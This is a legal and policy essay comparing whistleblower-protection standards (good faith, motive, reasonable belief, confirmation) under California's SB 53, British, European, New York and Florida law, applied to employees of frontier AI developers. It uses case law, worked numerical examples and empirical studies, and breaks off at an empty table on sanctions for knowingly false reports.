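SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Under § 1107.1(e)(1), as reproduced by FindLaw, the channel is open to any covered employee who "believes in good faith" that their information indicates a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. The company must update the reporter on its investigation every month and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. The section doesn't define good faith, but the phrase describes the employee's belief rather than the purpose of the report, so it most naturally means honesty.

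The ban on retaliation in § 1107.1(a) uses the stricter standard, "reasonable cause to believe". LawAI points out that an employee can therefore use the channel legitimately and still have no claim under § 1107.1(a) if the company discovers who sent the report and retaliates.

Suppose a biosecurity tester at a large frontier developer sees a model answer a set of questions about pathogens very well. He sincerely concludes that it could help an amateur start an epidemic. Others with his training would know that the questions came from textbooks and don't measure that ability, but he overlooks this. He reports his concern anonymously. Only four people had seen the results, so his manager soon works out who wrote the report and dismisses him.

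He was entitled to use the channel because his belief was honest. But he has no claim under § 1107.1(a), since a person with his training would not have had reasonable cause to believe the danger existed. Section 1102.5 doesn't help him either, because it also requires reasonable cause and he hadn't alleged a violation of law.

His anonymity could quite plausibly fail. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to identify the people who use the channel, especially if only covered employees can use it, which keeps the pool of possible reporters small. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify them.

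The tester might argue that the company broke § 1107.1(e), because a process that exposes its users is not a reasonable way to report anonymously. The section provides for attorney's fees in a successful action for "a violation of this section", which could include a violation of subsection (e). But that subsection has no rule about dismissal, so it is unclear whether he could sue under it or what he could recover. A company policy promising not to retaliate against good-faith reporters might give him a better argument, if a court would enforce it.

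LawAI also says SB 53 clearly prohibits retaliation against people who are qualified to use the channel. This overstates the protection, because by LawAI's own analysis, someone who uses the channel honestly but without reasonable cause has no claim under § 1107.1(a).

Even someone who reports with reasonable cause may be unprotected because of who received the report. Within the company, § 1107.1(a) protects only reports to a superior or to another covered employee with power to act on them. An in-house lawyer who runs the reporting channel may be neither. Section 1102.5 doesn't require the colleague who investigates to be a covered employee, so it fills this gap for reports that allege a violation of law, but not for reports of danger alone.

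One argument for using two standards is that a channel for early worries should accept hunches, while a right to sue the employer should perhaps require firmer grounds. But anonymity is then the only protection for an employee who reports an honest hunch, and employees who learn that the channel accepts good-faith concerns may wrongly assume that the ban on retaliation covers all such reports. California could fix this by protecting every honest report made through the channel, while still requiring reasonable cause for reports to the Attorney General.

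### Good faith as a proper motive

Retaliation law limits an employer's power to dismiss someone it no longer trusts. The justification is that the public benefits from workers' warnings, and supporters of a motive test argue that the law should protect only people who act for that benefit. The Council of Europe's Civil Law Convention on Corruption (1999) protects employees who report corruption on reasonable grounds and in good faith. According to its explanatory report, this protection "applies only to genuine cases and not to malicious ones".

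A motive test also discourages people from holding back safety information to use against their employer later. A researcher who finds a weak safeguard in March, and reports it in September only because a manager has blocked a promotion, has left the public at risk for six months. A motive test would deny protection to that researcher, and to workers who report a problem because they expect to lose their jobs and want to make dismissal legally risky.

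But the safeguard is equally weak whatever the researcher's motive. If the company can dismiss the researcher without penalty, the next resentful employee has a good reason to say nothing. Retaliation law already deals with tactical reports, because an employer can still dismiss a worker it would have dismissed anyway. The motive test makes a difference only when the report really did cause the retaliation.

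### The British good-faith condition

Britain used a motive test for about a decade and then largely abandoned it. Its Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 required good faith for most disclosures, as well as reasonable belief. The Act didn't define "good faith", so the Court of Appeal had to choose a meaning in *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre* (2004).

Mrs Street had been an administrator at the centre since 1989. According to *Blowing the whistle*, an account of the case by the law firm Thompsons, she accused her manager of setting up a secret account, travelling abroad for other organisations during working time, and making her work for them too. The centre ordered an independent investigation, but she refused to co-operate. The investigator cleared the manager and described Mrs Street as "at best misguided and at worst malicious". The centre suspended and then dismissed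 her.

The employment tribunal rejected her whistleblowing claim because it thought she acted out of personal antagonism towards the manager. It noted that many of the events were years old, that she had known about the alleged secret fund for months before acting, and that one disclosure mentioned in passing something she knew was untrue. The courts accepted that she believed her allegations were substantially true but, as the Law Gazette reported, the appeal tribunal held in 2003 that this belief was not enough.

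Street argued before the Court of Appeal that her motive was irrelevant. The judges disagreed. They noted that other conditions in the Act might already require honesty, and held that good faith could require more, depending on the context. Mixed motives would not necessarily defeat a claim, because a worker lacked good faith only if the predominant motive was something other than putting the wrong right. The court upheld the tribunal's finding about Street's motive.

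This is a sensible reading of the statute, because a reasonable belief is already an honest one and "good faith" would otherwise have added little. An argument against it is that the Act separately excluded people who acted for personal gain when making some disclosures, so Parliament could have named other bad motives if it had wanted to exclude them.

Street still had a claim of ordinary unfair dismissal, which British employees can bring whether or not they are whistleblowers, and her case went back to the tribunal to decide it. An at-will employee in California who failed a motive test would usually have no such claim.

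Critics objected that the condition turned hearings into trials of the reporter's character. The courts had already required evidence of motive before *Street*. Personnel Today's *ALM Medical Services v Bladon* describes a 2002 case in which a tribunal had not allowed evidence about the worker's good faith. The employer appealed, and the Court of Appeal ordered a full rehearing that would cover the worker's motives. Employers therefore had good reason to look for old quarrels and angry emails, even if the report was accurate.

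Employment Cases Update's *Meares v Medway Primary Care Trust* shows how this could work. An employee wrote a long, vehement letter complaining, among other things, that staff had been bullied and harassed. The tribunal held that she had written it to undermine her line manager, so the law did not protect it. She argued on appeal that the tribunal should have weighed the strength of each of her motives. The appeal tribunal held that the original tribunal only had to decide whether she had acted in good faith, as *Street* defined it. That seems to weaken the safeguard for people with mixed motives, since a tribunal can hardly identify the predominant motive without comparing them. The case is also typical of how grievances arise, because someone who has seen a manager bully staff is likely to dislike that manager.

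The Shipman Inquiry, a public inquiry into a family doctor who had murdered his patients, recommended in December 2004 that Parliament remove the words "in good faith". Parliament did so in section 18 of the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013*, which deleted the condition from the rules on disclosures to employers, ministers, regulators and others. According to the government's explanatory notes to the Act, tribunals now consider good faith when they decide the remedy, rather than whether the employer is liable. A worker who acts in bad faith can win but may receive up to 25% less compensation.

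The same Act added a requirement that the worker reasonably believe the disclosure to be in the public interest. The courts have not read this as bringing back the motive test. Local Government Lawyer's *Testing beliefs* describes *Chesterton v Nurmohamed* (2017), in which a worker admitted that his main concern was his own losses under his contract. He won because the problem he reported also affected a large group of managers. A worker can therefore be concerned mostly about his own pay and still reasonably believe that others have an interest in what he reports.

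Street would probably have passed this part of the test under the new law. She would still have had to reasonably believe what she reported and prove that the centre dismissed her for reporting it rather than, for example, for refusing to help the investigator.

### *Guja*, *Halet* and motive in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights still considers motive. It hears complaints against states under the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain as well as the EU countries. A whistleblower can complain that a dismissal or criminal conviction violated the right to freedom of expression in Article 10. This matters to AI workers mainly when ordinary whistleblower law doesn't protect them, for instance because they told the press about conduct that was dangerous but legal.

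In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the Court dealt with an employee in the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office. He gave a newspaper letters suggesting that a senior politician had put pressure on the office over a criminal case against four police officers, and the office dismissed him. The Court weighed six things:

- whether he had another effective way to report
- the public interest in the information
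- whether it was authentic
- the damage it caused
- whether he had acted in good faith
- how severe the punishment was

The Moldovan government challenged his motive. He said he had wanted to fight corruption, but he had not told the Moldovan courts so, and the government inferred that he really wanted to embarrass the people involved. The Court thought this inconclusive, because he might simply have been answering his employer's reasons for dismissing him. It found no sign of a grudge or a desire for personal advantage, and it ruled in his favor.

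In Guja, the Court said a personal grievance "would not justify a particularly strong level of protection". That suggests a bad motive weakens a claim without necessarily defeating it. But the Court also called motive a "determinant factor", and the case didn't settle whether a bad motive can defeat a claim, because Guja's motives were good.

In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the Court restated these criteria. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC and gave a journalist 16 documents, mostly the tax returns of multinational companies. The tax practices he exposed were legal in Luxembourg. PwC dismissed him, and the Luxembourg courts fined him €1,000. They accepted that he had not acted for profit or to harm his employer, so his good faith was not in dispute. The dispute was over whether the public interest outweighed the harm. The Court held that it did, and that his conviction violated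 Article 10.

In *Halet*, the Strasbourg court explained what it means by good faith. The person must have had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true and must not have pursued "any unlawful or unethical objectives". Someone who relies on a rumour, with no evidence, does not act in good faith. This test is stricter than one that requires only reasonable belief or only a proper motive.

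The Court also requires people to check what they report. Sincere belief does not excuse carelessness, but someone who has diligently tried to verify the information does not lose protection just because it later proves wrong. The Court contrasts this with *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), in which a hospital doctor reported suspicions that a colleague was practising euthanasia. The Court did not doubt that he believed this, but he lost because he had read only the patients' electronic files and not the paper files, which would have shown him that he was wrong.

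The Court also treats the choice of recipient as evidence of motive. It looks more favourably on a worker who first tried to solve the problem inside the company, or who did not go straight to the media. An AI researcher who may one day need Article 10 therefore has a reason to raise the problem internally first and keep a record of doing so. The EU Directive, by contrast, disregards the reporter's motive altogether. The same resentful engineer could have secure protection for reporting a breach of the AI Act to a regulator, but much less certain protection for telling a newspaper about a danger that breaks no law.

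### Four reporters under four rules

The differences are easier to see if four employees of a large frontier developer all allege to the state Attorney General that the company skipped a containment test its published safety framework requires.

1. **Honest, reasonable and wrong.** The first employee finds no record of the test in the usual log and asks two colleagues, who know nothing about it. The company had run the test but filed the result under another name.
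2. **Honest but unreasonable.** The second employee sincerely concludes that the company skipped the test, only because the model came out a week early. The company had run it.
3. **Correct but spiteful.** The third employee works on a different model, for which the company really did skip the test. He has seen the evidence, but reports it mainly to ruin a manager who blocked his promotion.
4. **Knowingly false.** The fourth employee watched the test take place and denies it in order to delay a rival team's launch.

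In the table, the honesty rule requires only a sincere belief, and the motive rule also requires that the reporter's main purpose was to fix the problem. The confirmation rule protects a report only if an investigation finds it correct.

| Reporter | Honesty | Motive | Reasonable belief | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, reasonable and wrong | Protected | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
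| Honest but unreasonable | Protected | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Correct but spiteful | Protected | Not protected | Protected | Protected |
| Knowingly false | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

Real laws often combine these rules. Before 2013, British law required both a proper motive and a reasonable belief, so it would have protected only the first employee. Since 2013, it would also protect the spiteful one, perhaps with less compensation. The European Court of Human Rights would probably protect the first if he had checked carefully enough, and it might also protect the spiteful one.

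Every rule denies protection to people who knowingly lie, so the fear of deliberate lies is a poor reason to prefer a good-faith standard to a reasonable-belief standard. The choice affects only honest employees whose beliefs were unreasonable, such as the one who inferred too much from an early release. Protecting her does little harm if she reports internally, but an accusation to the Attorney General can do more damage, and it is fair to expect her to check the log before making one.

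The motive rule is harder to defend. Of the four rules, only this one leaves the spiteful employee unprotected, and he is the only employee who found a real breach. If resentment should count against him at all, it is better to reduce his compensation than to let the company dismiss him for a true report.

The table also makes motive look simpler than it is. The first employee may have spent months telling the same manager that the company was rushing its tests, and may dislike him by now. Under *Street*, a tribunal would have to decide whether that dislike outweighed the safety concern, so even a careful and honest reporter could not be sure of protection.

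## The case for protecting only reports that prove correct

A rule that protects only reports that prove correct would let the company fire the careful employee in the last example, who reported that a safety test had been skipped when the company had run it and misfiled the record. Supporters have to defend that outcome, and their best argument starts with the people he accused.

An accusation does damage before anyone knows whether it is true. An engineer accused of skipping a test may lose her project while the company investigates. Only a few companies employ most of the specialists in her field, so the suspicion may follow her to her next job. The company may postpone a launch, and a regulator may hold details of its unreleased model. If the report is wrong, this harm was needless. The engineer could have done nothing to prevent it, but the person who reported her could have checked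 further or waited. Protecting only correct reports puts the risk of error on the person reporting, which gives him a strong reason to be sure.

It is also hard to prove that someone didn't believe his own report. A worker who expects to lose his job for poor performance can file a safety complaint and later insist that he believed it. His employer can't inspect his state of mind, but it can produce test records to show whether the complaint was correct.

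The Business Council of New York State, an employers' association, comes closest to defending the full position. It opposed a series of bills to protect workers who reasonably believed that their employer had broken the law, calling that test "fuzzy, unclear". In its memo on one of them, *A.2139 (Benedetto) / S.1517 (Klein)*, it made this objection under the heading "Decreased employee responsibility" and asked for "a firm standard". Elsewhere it warned that employers could face legal action whenever an employee wanted a court to judge whether a belief was reasonable.

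However, the standard gives a clear answer only in hindsight. A manager deciding whether to dismiss someone may not know whether the report is right either. A court then has to decide whether the company broke the law, which can take more expert evidence than deciding whether the worker had good grounds for thinking it did. The argument about checking also assumes that the worker can check, but the employer usually controls the records and can find out the truth far more easily.

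### What AI companies asked for

AI companies have objected to whistleblower provisions mainly because of their breadth and the risk to trade secrets, which is a narrower complaint than objecting to any protection for mistaken reports. The clearest example is from the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risk that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of a state Assembly committee on 23 July that the bill's language could lead to "spurious 'whistleblowing' that leaks IP", or disrupt companies for reasons barely related to catastrophe. It asked legislators to protect only reports that a company had made false statements about its safety protocol or failed to follow it. It also asked them to remove contractors from the provisions, a category it thought might extend "from data labelers to food vendors".

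Anthropic did not ask that a report prove correct. It wrote that it did not intend to limit the existing protections in California's Labor Code, which already included the reasonable-cause standard in § 1102.5. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic still listed "overly expansive whistleblower protections that are subject to abuse" among its concerns, but it expected the burden to be manageable and thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

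The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, gave a similar account in the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. He said companies had pressed the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, about the harm from protecting insiders who might reveal proprietary information. Early drafts covered contractors and board members, but the final law covers only certain employees. Wiener's office would not say who had asked for the change.

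Trade secrets are a weak reason to protect only reports that prove correct, because a true report can expose as much as a false one. An accurate account of how a model escaped its test environment may be the most sensitive of all. Defenders of the rule can reply that a correct report at least gives the public something in return for the lost secret. But a legislature can limit the loss directly by restricting who may receive the information and requiring them to keep it confidential. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already does some of this by giving people immunity from trade-secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a *suspected* violation of law.

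California's SB 53 requires only that a whistleblower have reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but some critics misread it as close to protecting only reports that prove correct. Tracy Rosenberg of the group Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause, and the newspaper describes the law as protecting someone who "accurately predicts" a catastrophe.

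### *Bordell* and the New York rule

From 1984 until January 2022, New York protected employees of private employers only if their reports proved correct. The old § 740 of its Labor Law covered an employee who disclosed a practice "that is in violation of law" and that created a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The courts read "is" to require an actual violation.

Frank Bordell worked for General Electric (GE) as a health physicist, or radiation safety specialist, at an atomic power laboratory. He told his superiors that as many as seven employees might have received enough radiation to trigger mandatory reporting to the US Department of Energy. He was dissatisfied with their response and went to the department himself. GE suspended him three weeks later and dismissed him eight days after that.

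Bordell conceded in court that GE had not broken any rule, but argued that § 740 should protect someone who reasonably believed that it had. In *Bordell v. Gen. Elec. Co.* (1996), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, held that a claim required "proof of an actual violation". He therefore lost, regardless of how good his grounds were or whether GE had dismissed him for going to the department.

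The judges did not endorse the policy. In *Frank L. Bordell v. General Electric Company*, the lower appellate ruling that the high court approved, Mercure (1995) wrote that a reasonable-belief standard would further the statute's purpose of encouraging reports, but he thought the legislature had deliberately rejected it. Three bills containing that standard had failed before § 740 passed, and in 1986 legislators added reasonable belief to the parallel law for public employees but did not change the wording for private employees.

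Bordell's figures were preliminary, and Mercure's opinion records his allegation that GE had prevented further investigation that could have tested his assumptions. If he was right, the result looks worse, because the employer blocked the inquiry that might have confirmed his report. Bordell also pointed to a Department of Energy order that forbade contractors to punish employees for good-faith complaints, and argued that his dismissal was itself the violation § 740 required. Mercure rejected this argument as circular, because GE could not have dismissed Bordell for reporting a dismissal that had not happened yet.

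The Court of Appeals softened the rule slightly in 2014, when it held that employees did not have to name the law their employer had broken when they complained, according to Pospis Law's *Court of Appeals Broadly Interprets New York's General Whistleblower Statute* (2014). They still had to prove a violation in the end. The old rule could therefore protect someone who was right for poor reasons, but it was much harder on anyone reporting a risk. In a dispute over a hospital's disposal of tubing waste, the New York Supreme Court (2017), a trial court despite its name, said the law required an actual violation, "as opposed to a possible" one, and "an actual and substantial present danger". The hospital relied on a finding by federal workplace-safety officials that its procedures were lawful.

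Under that rule, an AI researcher could have been right about a danger and still had no protection, because the danger also had to come from a breach of law.

### Why New York changed its law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment in October 2021 that took effect on 26 January 2022, according to Proskauer's *New York's Whistleblower Protection Law Is Dramatically Expanded* (2021). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2021) inserted "reasonably believes" before the reference to a violation and separated the two old conditions. An employee can now report either a suspected violation, even if it endangers no one, or a suspected danger, even if it breaks no law.

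In their written justification, reproduced in *New York Whistleblower Protection* (2021), the sponsors criticised the actual-violation requirement and said it had left private employees less protected than public ones, whom the reasonable-belief standard had covered since 1986. They also objected that the danger requirement excluded reports of matters such as sexual harassment and tax evasion. The pandemic made the bill more urgent. When the state Senate passed a version in July 2020, its sponsor Jessica Ramos said that essential workers were losing their jobs for revealing that employers had not supplied enough protective equipment (New York State Senate, *Senator Jessica Ramos Passes Bill Expanding Whistleblower Protections to Workers*, 2020). In Office of Governor Kathy Hochul's *Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Protecting Employees from Retaliation*, she said that workers should know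 that raising an alarm "will not come back to haunt them".

Legislators kept one protection for employers, which lets a court order an employee to pay the employer's legal fees if the lawsuit had no basis in law or fact. This partly answers the Business Council's fear of endless litigation and penalises baseless lawsuits without making every mistaken report a ground for dismissal.

Bordell would have a much better case today. He raised the problem internally first, as § 740 usually requires, and a court would ask whether a health physicist with his data could reasonably have suspected a violation or a danger. The amendment also matters for AI workers because, according to the San Francisco Public Press, New York relies on § 740 to protect them.

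### Where the truth of the report still matters

Florida still has an actual-violation rule. In *Gessner v. Southern Company*, a worker had objected to practices that included repairing hydrogen lines while turbines were running and stopping furnace fans with wooden blocks, according to HRD's *Florida ruling makes whistleblower retaliation claims harder for fired workers*. The state's Supreme Court ruled against him in May 2026. Morgan Lewis' *Florida Supreme Court Clarifies Standard for Private Sector Whistleblowers Act Claims* (2026) explains that he had argued only that he believed the practices were illegal, while the statute does not mention the employee's state of mind. The law firm welcomed the decision as giving employers clarity and predictability.

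The Florida rule does not require a completed violation by the employer. Mondaq's *Florida Supreme Court Holds That Private Whistleblowers Must Allege and Prove* quotes the court as asking whether the activity, policy or practice "constitutes a violation of the law". Kelley Kronenberg's *Florida Supreme Court Raises the Bar for Whistleblower Claims* therefore tells employers that the ruling "is not a clean sweep". Even so, a Florida engineer who warned that a model might escape would need to identify a practice that was itself unlawful.

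The federal criminal ban on retaliation, which Congress added in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, also covers only truthful information. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1513(e), *Retaliating against a witness, victim, or an informant*, anyone who knowingly harms a person's livelihood in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer "truthful information" about a federal offence can go to prison for up to ten years. The same Act's civil protection, which the Board applied in *Sylvester*, requires only a reasonable belief.

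The criminal ban is less strict than New York's old rule, since it covers information about the "possible commission" of an offence. An employee who accurately describes a suspicious log to an FBI agent has given truthful information even if nobody committed a crime, though an employee who misreads the log may not have. A higher standard is easier to justify here because the person who retaliated faces prison, whereas a civil claim compensates the worker. But Gitau and colleagues point out that the ban does not apply to reports to Congress, and it does not cover dangers that break no federal criminal law.

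### A correct warning of a 10 percent chance

Requiring that a report prove correct works tolerably well for claims about the past, such as whether a company ran a test, but badly for claims about what might happen. Suppose 100 engineers each warn that a different planned experiment has a 10 percent chance of leading a model to cause serious harm, and their estimates are all correct. If their companies run the experiments as planned, about 10 will lead to harm. A rule that protects engineers only if the harm occurs would leave the other 90 or so open to dismissal, even though their warnings were equally accurate.

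The harm also wouldn't prove the 10 protected engineers right. A colleague who announced without evidence that disaster was certain would get the same protection after the same accident. One outcome can't distinguish an estimate of 10 percent from one of 90 percent. Hundreds of predictions could show whether someone's 10 percent warnings come true about a tenth of the time, but few employees will ever make more than one or two such reports.

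The company should still want to hear the warning. If, for illustration, the harm would cost $50 million and a $1 million precaution would prevent it, a 10 percent risk is an expected loss of $5 million, five times the cost of the precaution. It would be a mistake to call the warning a false alarm in the nine cases out of ten where nothing happens, because the person who gave it never said the harm was likely.

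### What the engineer stands to lose

The effect on her decision is easier to see with some numbers. The following are illustrative assumptions, not estimates from any study:

- The chance that the company dismisses her for reporting is 30 percent.
- Dismissal costs her $400,000 in pay and shares.
- If the law protects her report, she recovers $200,000 on average. The average allows for claims that fail on other grounds, such as causation.
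- If the law doesn't protect her report, she recovers nothing.

Her expected loss is the chance of dismissal multiplied by what she would lose if dismissed, minus any expected recovery. Under a confirmation rule that protects her only after the harm occurs, she has a 10 percent chance of protection, so her expected loss is 0.3 × ($400,000 − 0.1 × $200,000). Under a belief rule, suppose she has good evidence and a 90 percent chance of persuading a court that her belief was reasonable.

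| Rule | Chance of protection | Expected recovery if dismissed | Expected loss from reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No whistleblower law | 0% | $0 | $120,000 |
| Confirmation by the harm | 10% | $20,000 | $114,000 |
| Reasonable belief | 90% | $180,000 | $66,000 |

Compared with having no law, the confirmation rule lowers her expected loss by $6,000 and the belief rule lowers it by $54,000. Different assumptions about pay, recovery or the risk of dismissal would change both amounts, but the belief rule's reduction would still be nine times as large, because the ratio depends only on the chance of protection under each rule.

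The table probably makes the confirmation rule look better than it is, because it assumes the same chance of dismissal under both rules. A company that dismisses her expects to pay her $20,000 under the confirmation rule and $180,000 under the belief rule, so the confirmation rule gives it less reason not to dismiss her.

If the harm had a 95 percent chance of occurring, her expected loss under the confirmation rule would be $63,000, slightly less than under the belief rule, because she would not have to persuade a court that her belief was reasonable. The confirmation rule therefore most discourages warnings about improbable disasters.

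A supporter of the confirmation rule could fairly object that the calculation leaves out the people whom mistaken reports hurt. How much this matters depends partly on how often such reports occur. But this engineer made no mistake, and the rule would still leave her unprotected nine times in ten.

### Confirming the risk instead of the harm

The best reply is that an investigator could confirm the risk before any harm occurs, just as an inspector can find corroded cables before a bridge collapses. The investigator could establish that a test environment had a connection to the internet, or that a company had left out a safeguard it promised. AI may suit this approach better than some older industries, because engineers can run a model thousands of times in a sealed copy of the environment and count how often it escapes.

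This version of the rule is much better for the engineer. If an investigation had a 60 percent chance of confirming the risk, her expected loss in the example would fall from $114,000 to $84,000, which closes more than half the gap with the belief rule. But someone has to investigate. If there were only a 50 percent chance that anyone would, her chance of protection would drop to 30 percent and her expected loss would rise to $102,000. GE's alleged conduct towards Bordell shows why a worker might not want to rely on the employer to investigate.

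Even a willing investigator may be unable to establish how likely serious harm is. Repeated tests can show how often a model escapes from one environment, but they reveal much less about what it would do afterwards or how many people it would hurt. One competent expert might put the chance of serious harm at 3 percent and another at 15 percent. If the law required confirmation of a "material" risk, the reporter's job could depend on which expert the company hired.

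By the time of the investigation, the company may also have retrained the model, and people may have learned things that nobody knew when she spoke. Judging her warning by that later knowledge would bring back the original problem in a milder form. If the investigator instead considers only the evidence available at the time, the test is whether a competent person could have seen a serious risk in it, which is very close to asking whether her belief was reasonable.

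The two tests still differ when the company has evidence the engineer could not see. She may have known the environment was connected to the internet but not that another team had installed a device to block outgoing traffic. An investigator with full access would find little risk, although her warning was sensible given what she knew. A confirmation rule would let the company fire her for the warning because it was wrong, even though the company had never told her about the safeguard that made it wrong.

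Confirmation would be more useful as an additional route to protection than as a requirement for it. A worker whose grounds seemed weak could then keep her job if an independent investigation found the danger was real, and a worker with good grounds would be protected without having to wait for an investigation.

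## Whether protecting mistaken reports invites false ones, and how knowingly false reports are handled

The case for protecting only correct reports is stronger if protecting mistaken ones also encourages workers to invent dangers to make themselves harder to fire. Frank Anechiarico and James Jacobs wrote in 1996 that some poor performers in New York City's administration claimed to be whistleblowers to keep their jobs. They didn't count how many did this, and hardly anyone has counted such cases since.

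### A laboratory test of belief against fact

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, tested whether protecting mistaken reports invites false ones. In their experiment, 648 people, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg, played 30 rounds in changing groups of four, each made up of an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander.

The employer could break a rule, which earned it 50 points and harmed the bystander. The employee decided whether to report the employer if it had broken the rule, and whether to report it if it had not. The prosecutor saw only whether there was a report and could pay for an investigation, which always revealed the truth and cost a guilty employer 60 points. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee, who then lost a wage of 40 points. About half the employees were less productive than an outside replacement,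 so the employer had a reason to dismiss them even without a report.

Each participant played under one rule. The main rules gave employees no protection, or protected them from dismissal if they made any report, if their report led to an investigation, or if the investigation confirmed their report. *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017), an earlier version of the study, called protection for any report "belief-based" and protection for confirmed reports "fact-based".

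| Result | No protection | Any report | Investigated report | Confirmed report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported a guilty employer | 76% | 97% | 90% | 92% |
| More productive employees who reported a guilty employer | 64% | 89% | 81% | 80% |
| Less productive employees who reported an innocent employer | 23% | 81% | 72% | 19% |
| More productive employees who reported an innocent employer | 14% | 38% | 27% | 5% |
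| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% | 54% | 76% |
| Reports that the prosecutor investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% | 79% |

Protecting any report produced more true reports and many more false ones. Prosecutors responded by investigating fewer reports, and 38 percent of misbehaviour went undetected, compared with 29 percent when nobody had protection. The protection did not significantly reduce misbehaviour by employers.

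The prosecutors' caution was partly sensible. A prosecutor lost 20 points for investigating an innocent employer, 10 for investigating a guilty one, and 20 for ignoring misbehaviour. With those payoffs, investigating is worthwhile only if more than two-thirds of reports are true. The share of true reports met that threshold without protection but fell below it when any report earned protection.

However, 76 percent of reports were true under the confirmation rule, which also met the threshold, yet prosecutors investigated only 79 percent of them. They investigated the same share when barely half of the reports were true. Mechtenberg and colleagues conclude that false reports cannot fully explain the prosecutors' reluctance, and suggest that prosecutors may trust reports too little once whistleblowers have protection. In the 2017 version, Mechtenberg and colleagues concluded that stricter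 requirements led to better outcomes, but in the 2020 version they write that their confirmation rule is not a policy recommendation.

The experiment provides little evidence about honest mistakes, because the employees always knew the truth. Every incorrect report was a lie, and employees who reported correctly could expect an investigation to confirm it. The confirmation rule therefore placed on them almost none of the burden it would place on an engineer warning of a 10 percent risk. In one test in the 2017 version, investigations missed 30 percent of misbehaviour. Less productive employees still reported misbehaviour 86 percent of the time and more productive employees 76 percent, not significantly below the rates with perfect investigations. This is some evidence that people will tolerate a moderate risk of an investigator wrongly rejecting their report, though the engineer would face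 a much larger risk of going unprotected.

The experiment also made lying unusually attractive. A report gave complete protection from dismissal, nobody checked whether the employee's belief was reasonable, and a liar faced no penalty. Real laws give the worker a legal claim, which may take years to resolve, and the employer can still dismiss the worker for an unrelated reason. Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer false reports in practice, partly because making one can damage an employee's career.

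The results also depended on how much the employer gained by dismissing people. In two further versions, a replacement was no more productive than the weaker employees. When any report was protected, those employees' false-report rate was then 61 percent instead of 81 percent. Protection also seemed to deter their employers from breaking the rule, which 32 percent did with protection and 50 percent did without it. The experiment is good evidence that some people will lie for job security when lying carries no penalty, but the 81 percent figure can't be used to estimate how many AI workers would.

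### Why "unsubstantiated" does not mean "false"

NAVEX, which sells hotlines and case-management software, collected 2.37 million reports from 4,052 organisations in 2025. According to its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), the median organisation substantiated 44 percent of the allegations it resolved, down from 46 percent the year before. The other 56 percent were not necessarily lies, so the figure does not show how many reports were knowingly false.

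NAVEX counts a report as substantiated if an investigation finds it at least partly correct, and as unsubstantiated if it proves "inaccurate as reported". It leaves out cases with too little information to decide. An unsubstantiated report may be a lie, but it may also come from someone who reasonably relied on a misfiled test result, or concern a real problem that the reporter described wrongly or the investigator failed to find. None of NAVEX's categories records what the reporter knew, so its figures can't be used to estimate how many reports were knowingly false.

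The substantiation rate also varied widely, from 28 to 62 percent across the middle half of organisations. It seems unlikely that employees lie so much more in some companies than in others. Differences in what they report and how thoroughly companies investigate are more plausible causes.

Substantiation rates also vary widely by the subject of the report. Across all organisations, investigators substantiated 64 percent of health and safety allegations and 69 percent of product quality and safety allegations, but only 16 percent of retaliation allegations. An inspector can photograph a blocked fire exit, whereas a retaliation finding usually depends on a manager's reasons. In a retaliation case, the company is also investigating its own conduct.

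Anonymous reports had a median substantiation rate of 34 percent, compared with 50 percent for named ones. The gap could mean that people who knowingly make false reports prefer anonymity, but investigators also find it harder to question someone they can't identify. At the median organisation, only 31 percent of anonymous reporters returned to the system to follow up.

Government figures on dismissed cases also do not measure how many reports were false. The US Department of Labor dismissed 56 percent of the 27,921 whistleblower cases it decided between 2006 and 2016, according to Mechtenberg and colleagues, but those cases concerned retaliation. A worker whose report was accurate can still lose such a case by filing late or by failing to show that the report caused the firing.

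Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. Companies with more reports later had fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and paid less in both. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of a working version of the study, they reported that a one standard deviation increase in the use of a reporting system was associated with 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4 percent lower settlements.

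That association would be surprising if most additional reports were malicious or useless, but it doesn't show that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Well-run companies may both encourage reporting and give people fewer reasons to sue, and companies with weaker governance did use their systems less, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog summary. The study also compared how much employees used internal systems, not the legal standards that protected them, so it can't show what happens when a legislature replaces one standard with another. The study isn't independent of the substantiation figures either, because its reports came from NAVEX, as Welch said in Security Magazine.

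### Sanctions for knowing falsehood

A legislature can protect people who make honest mistakes in their reports and still punish those who lie. Most rules that do so require proof that the reporter knew the report was false, but a few penalise carelessness or bad motives instead.

| Consequence | What someone must show | Who has to show it |
|---|---|---|
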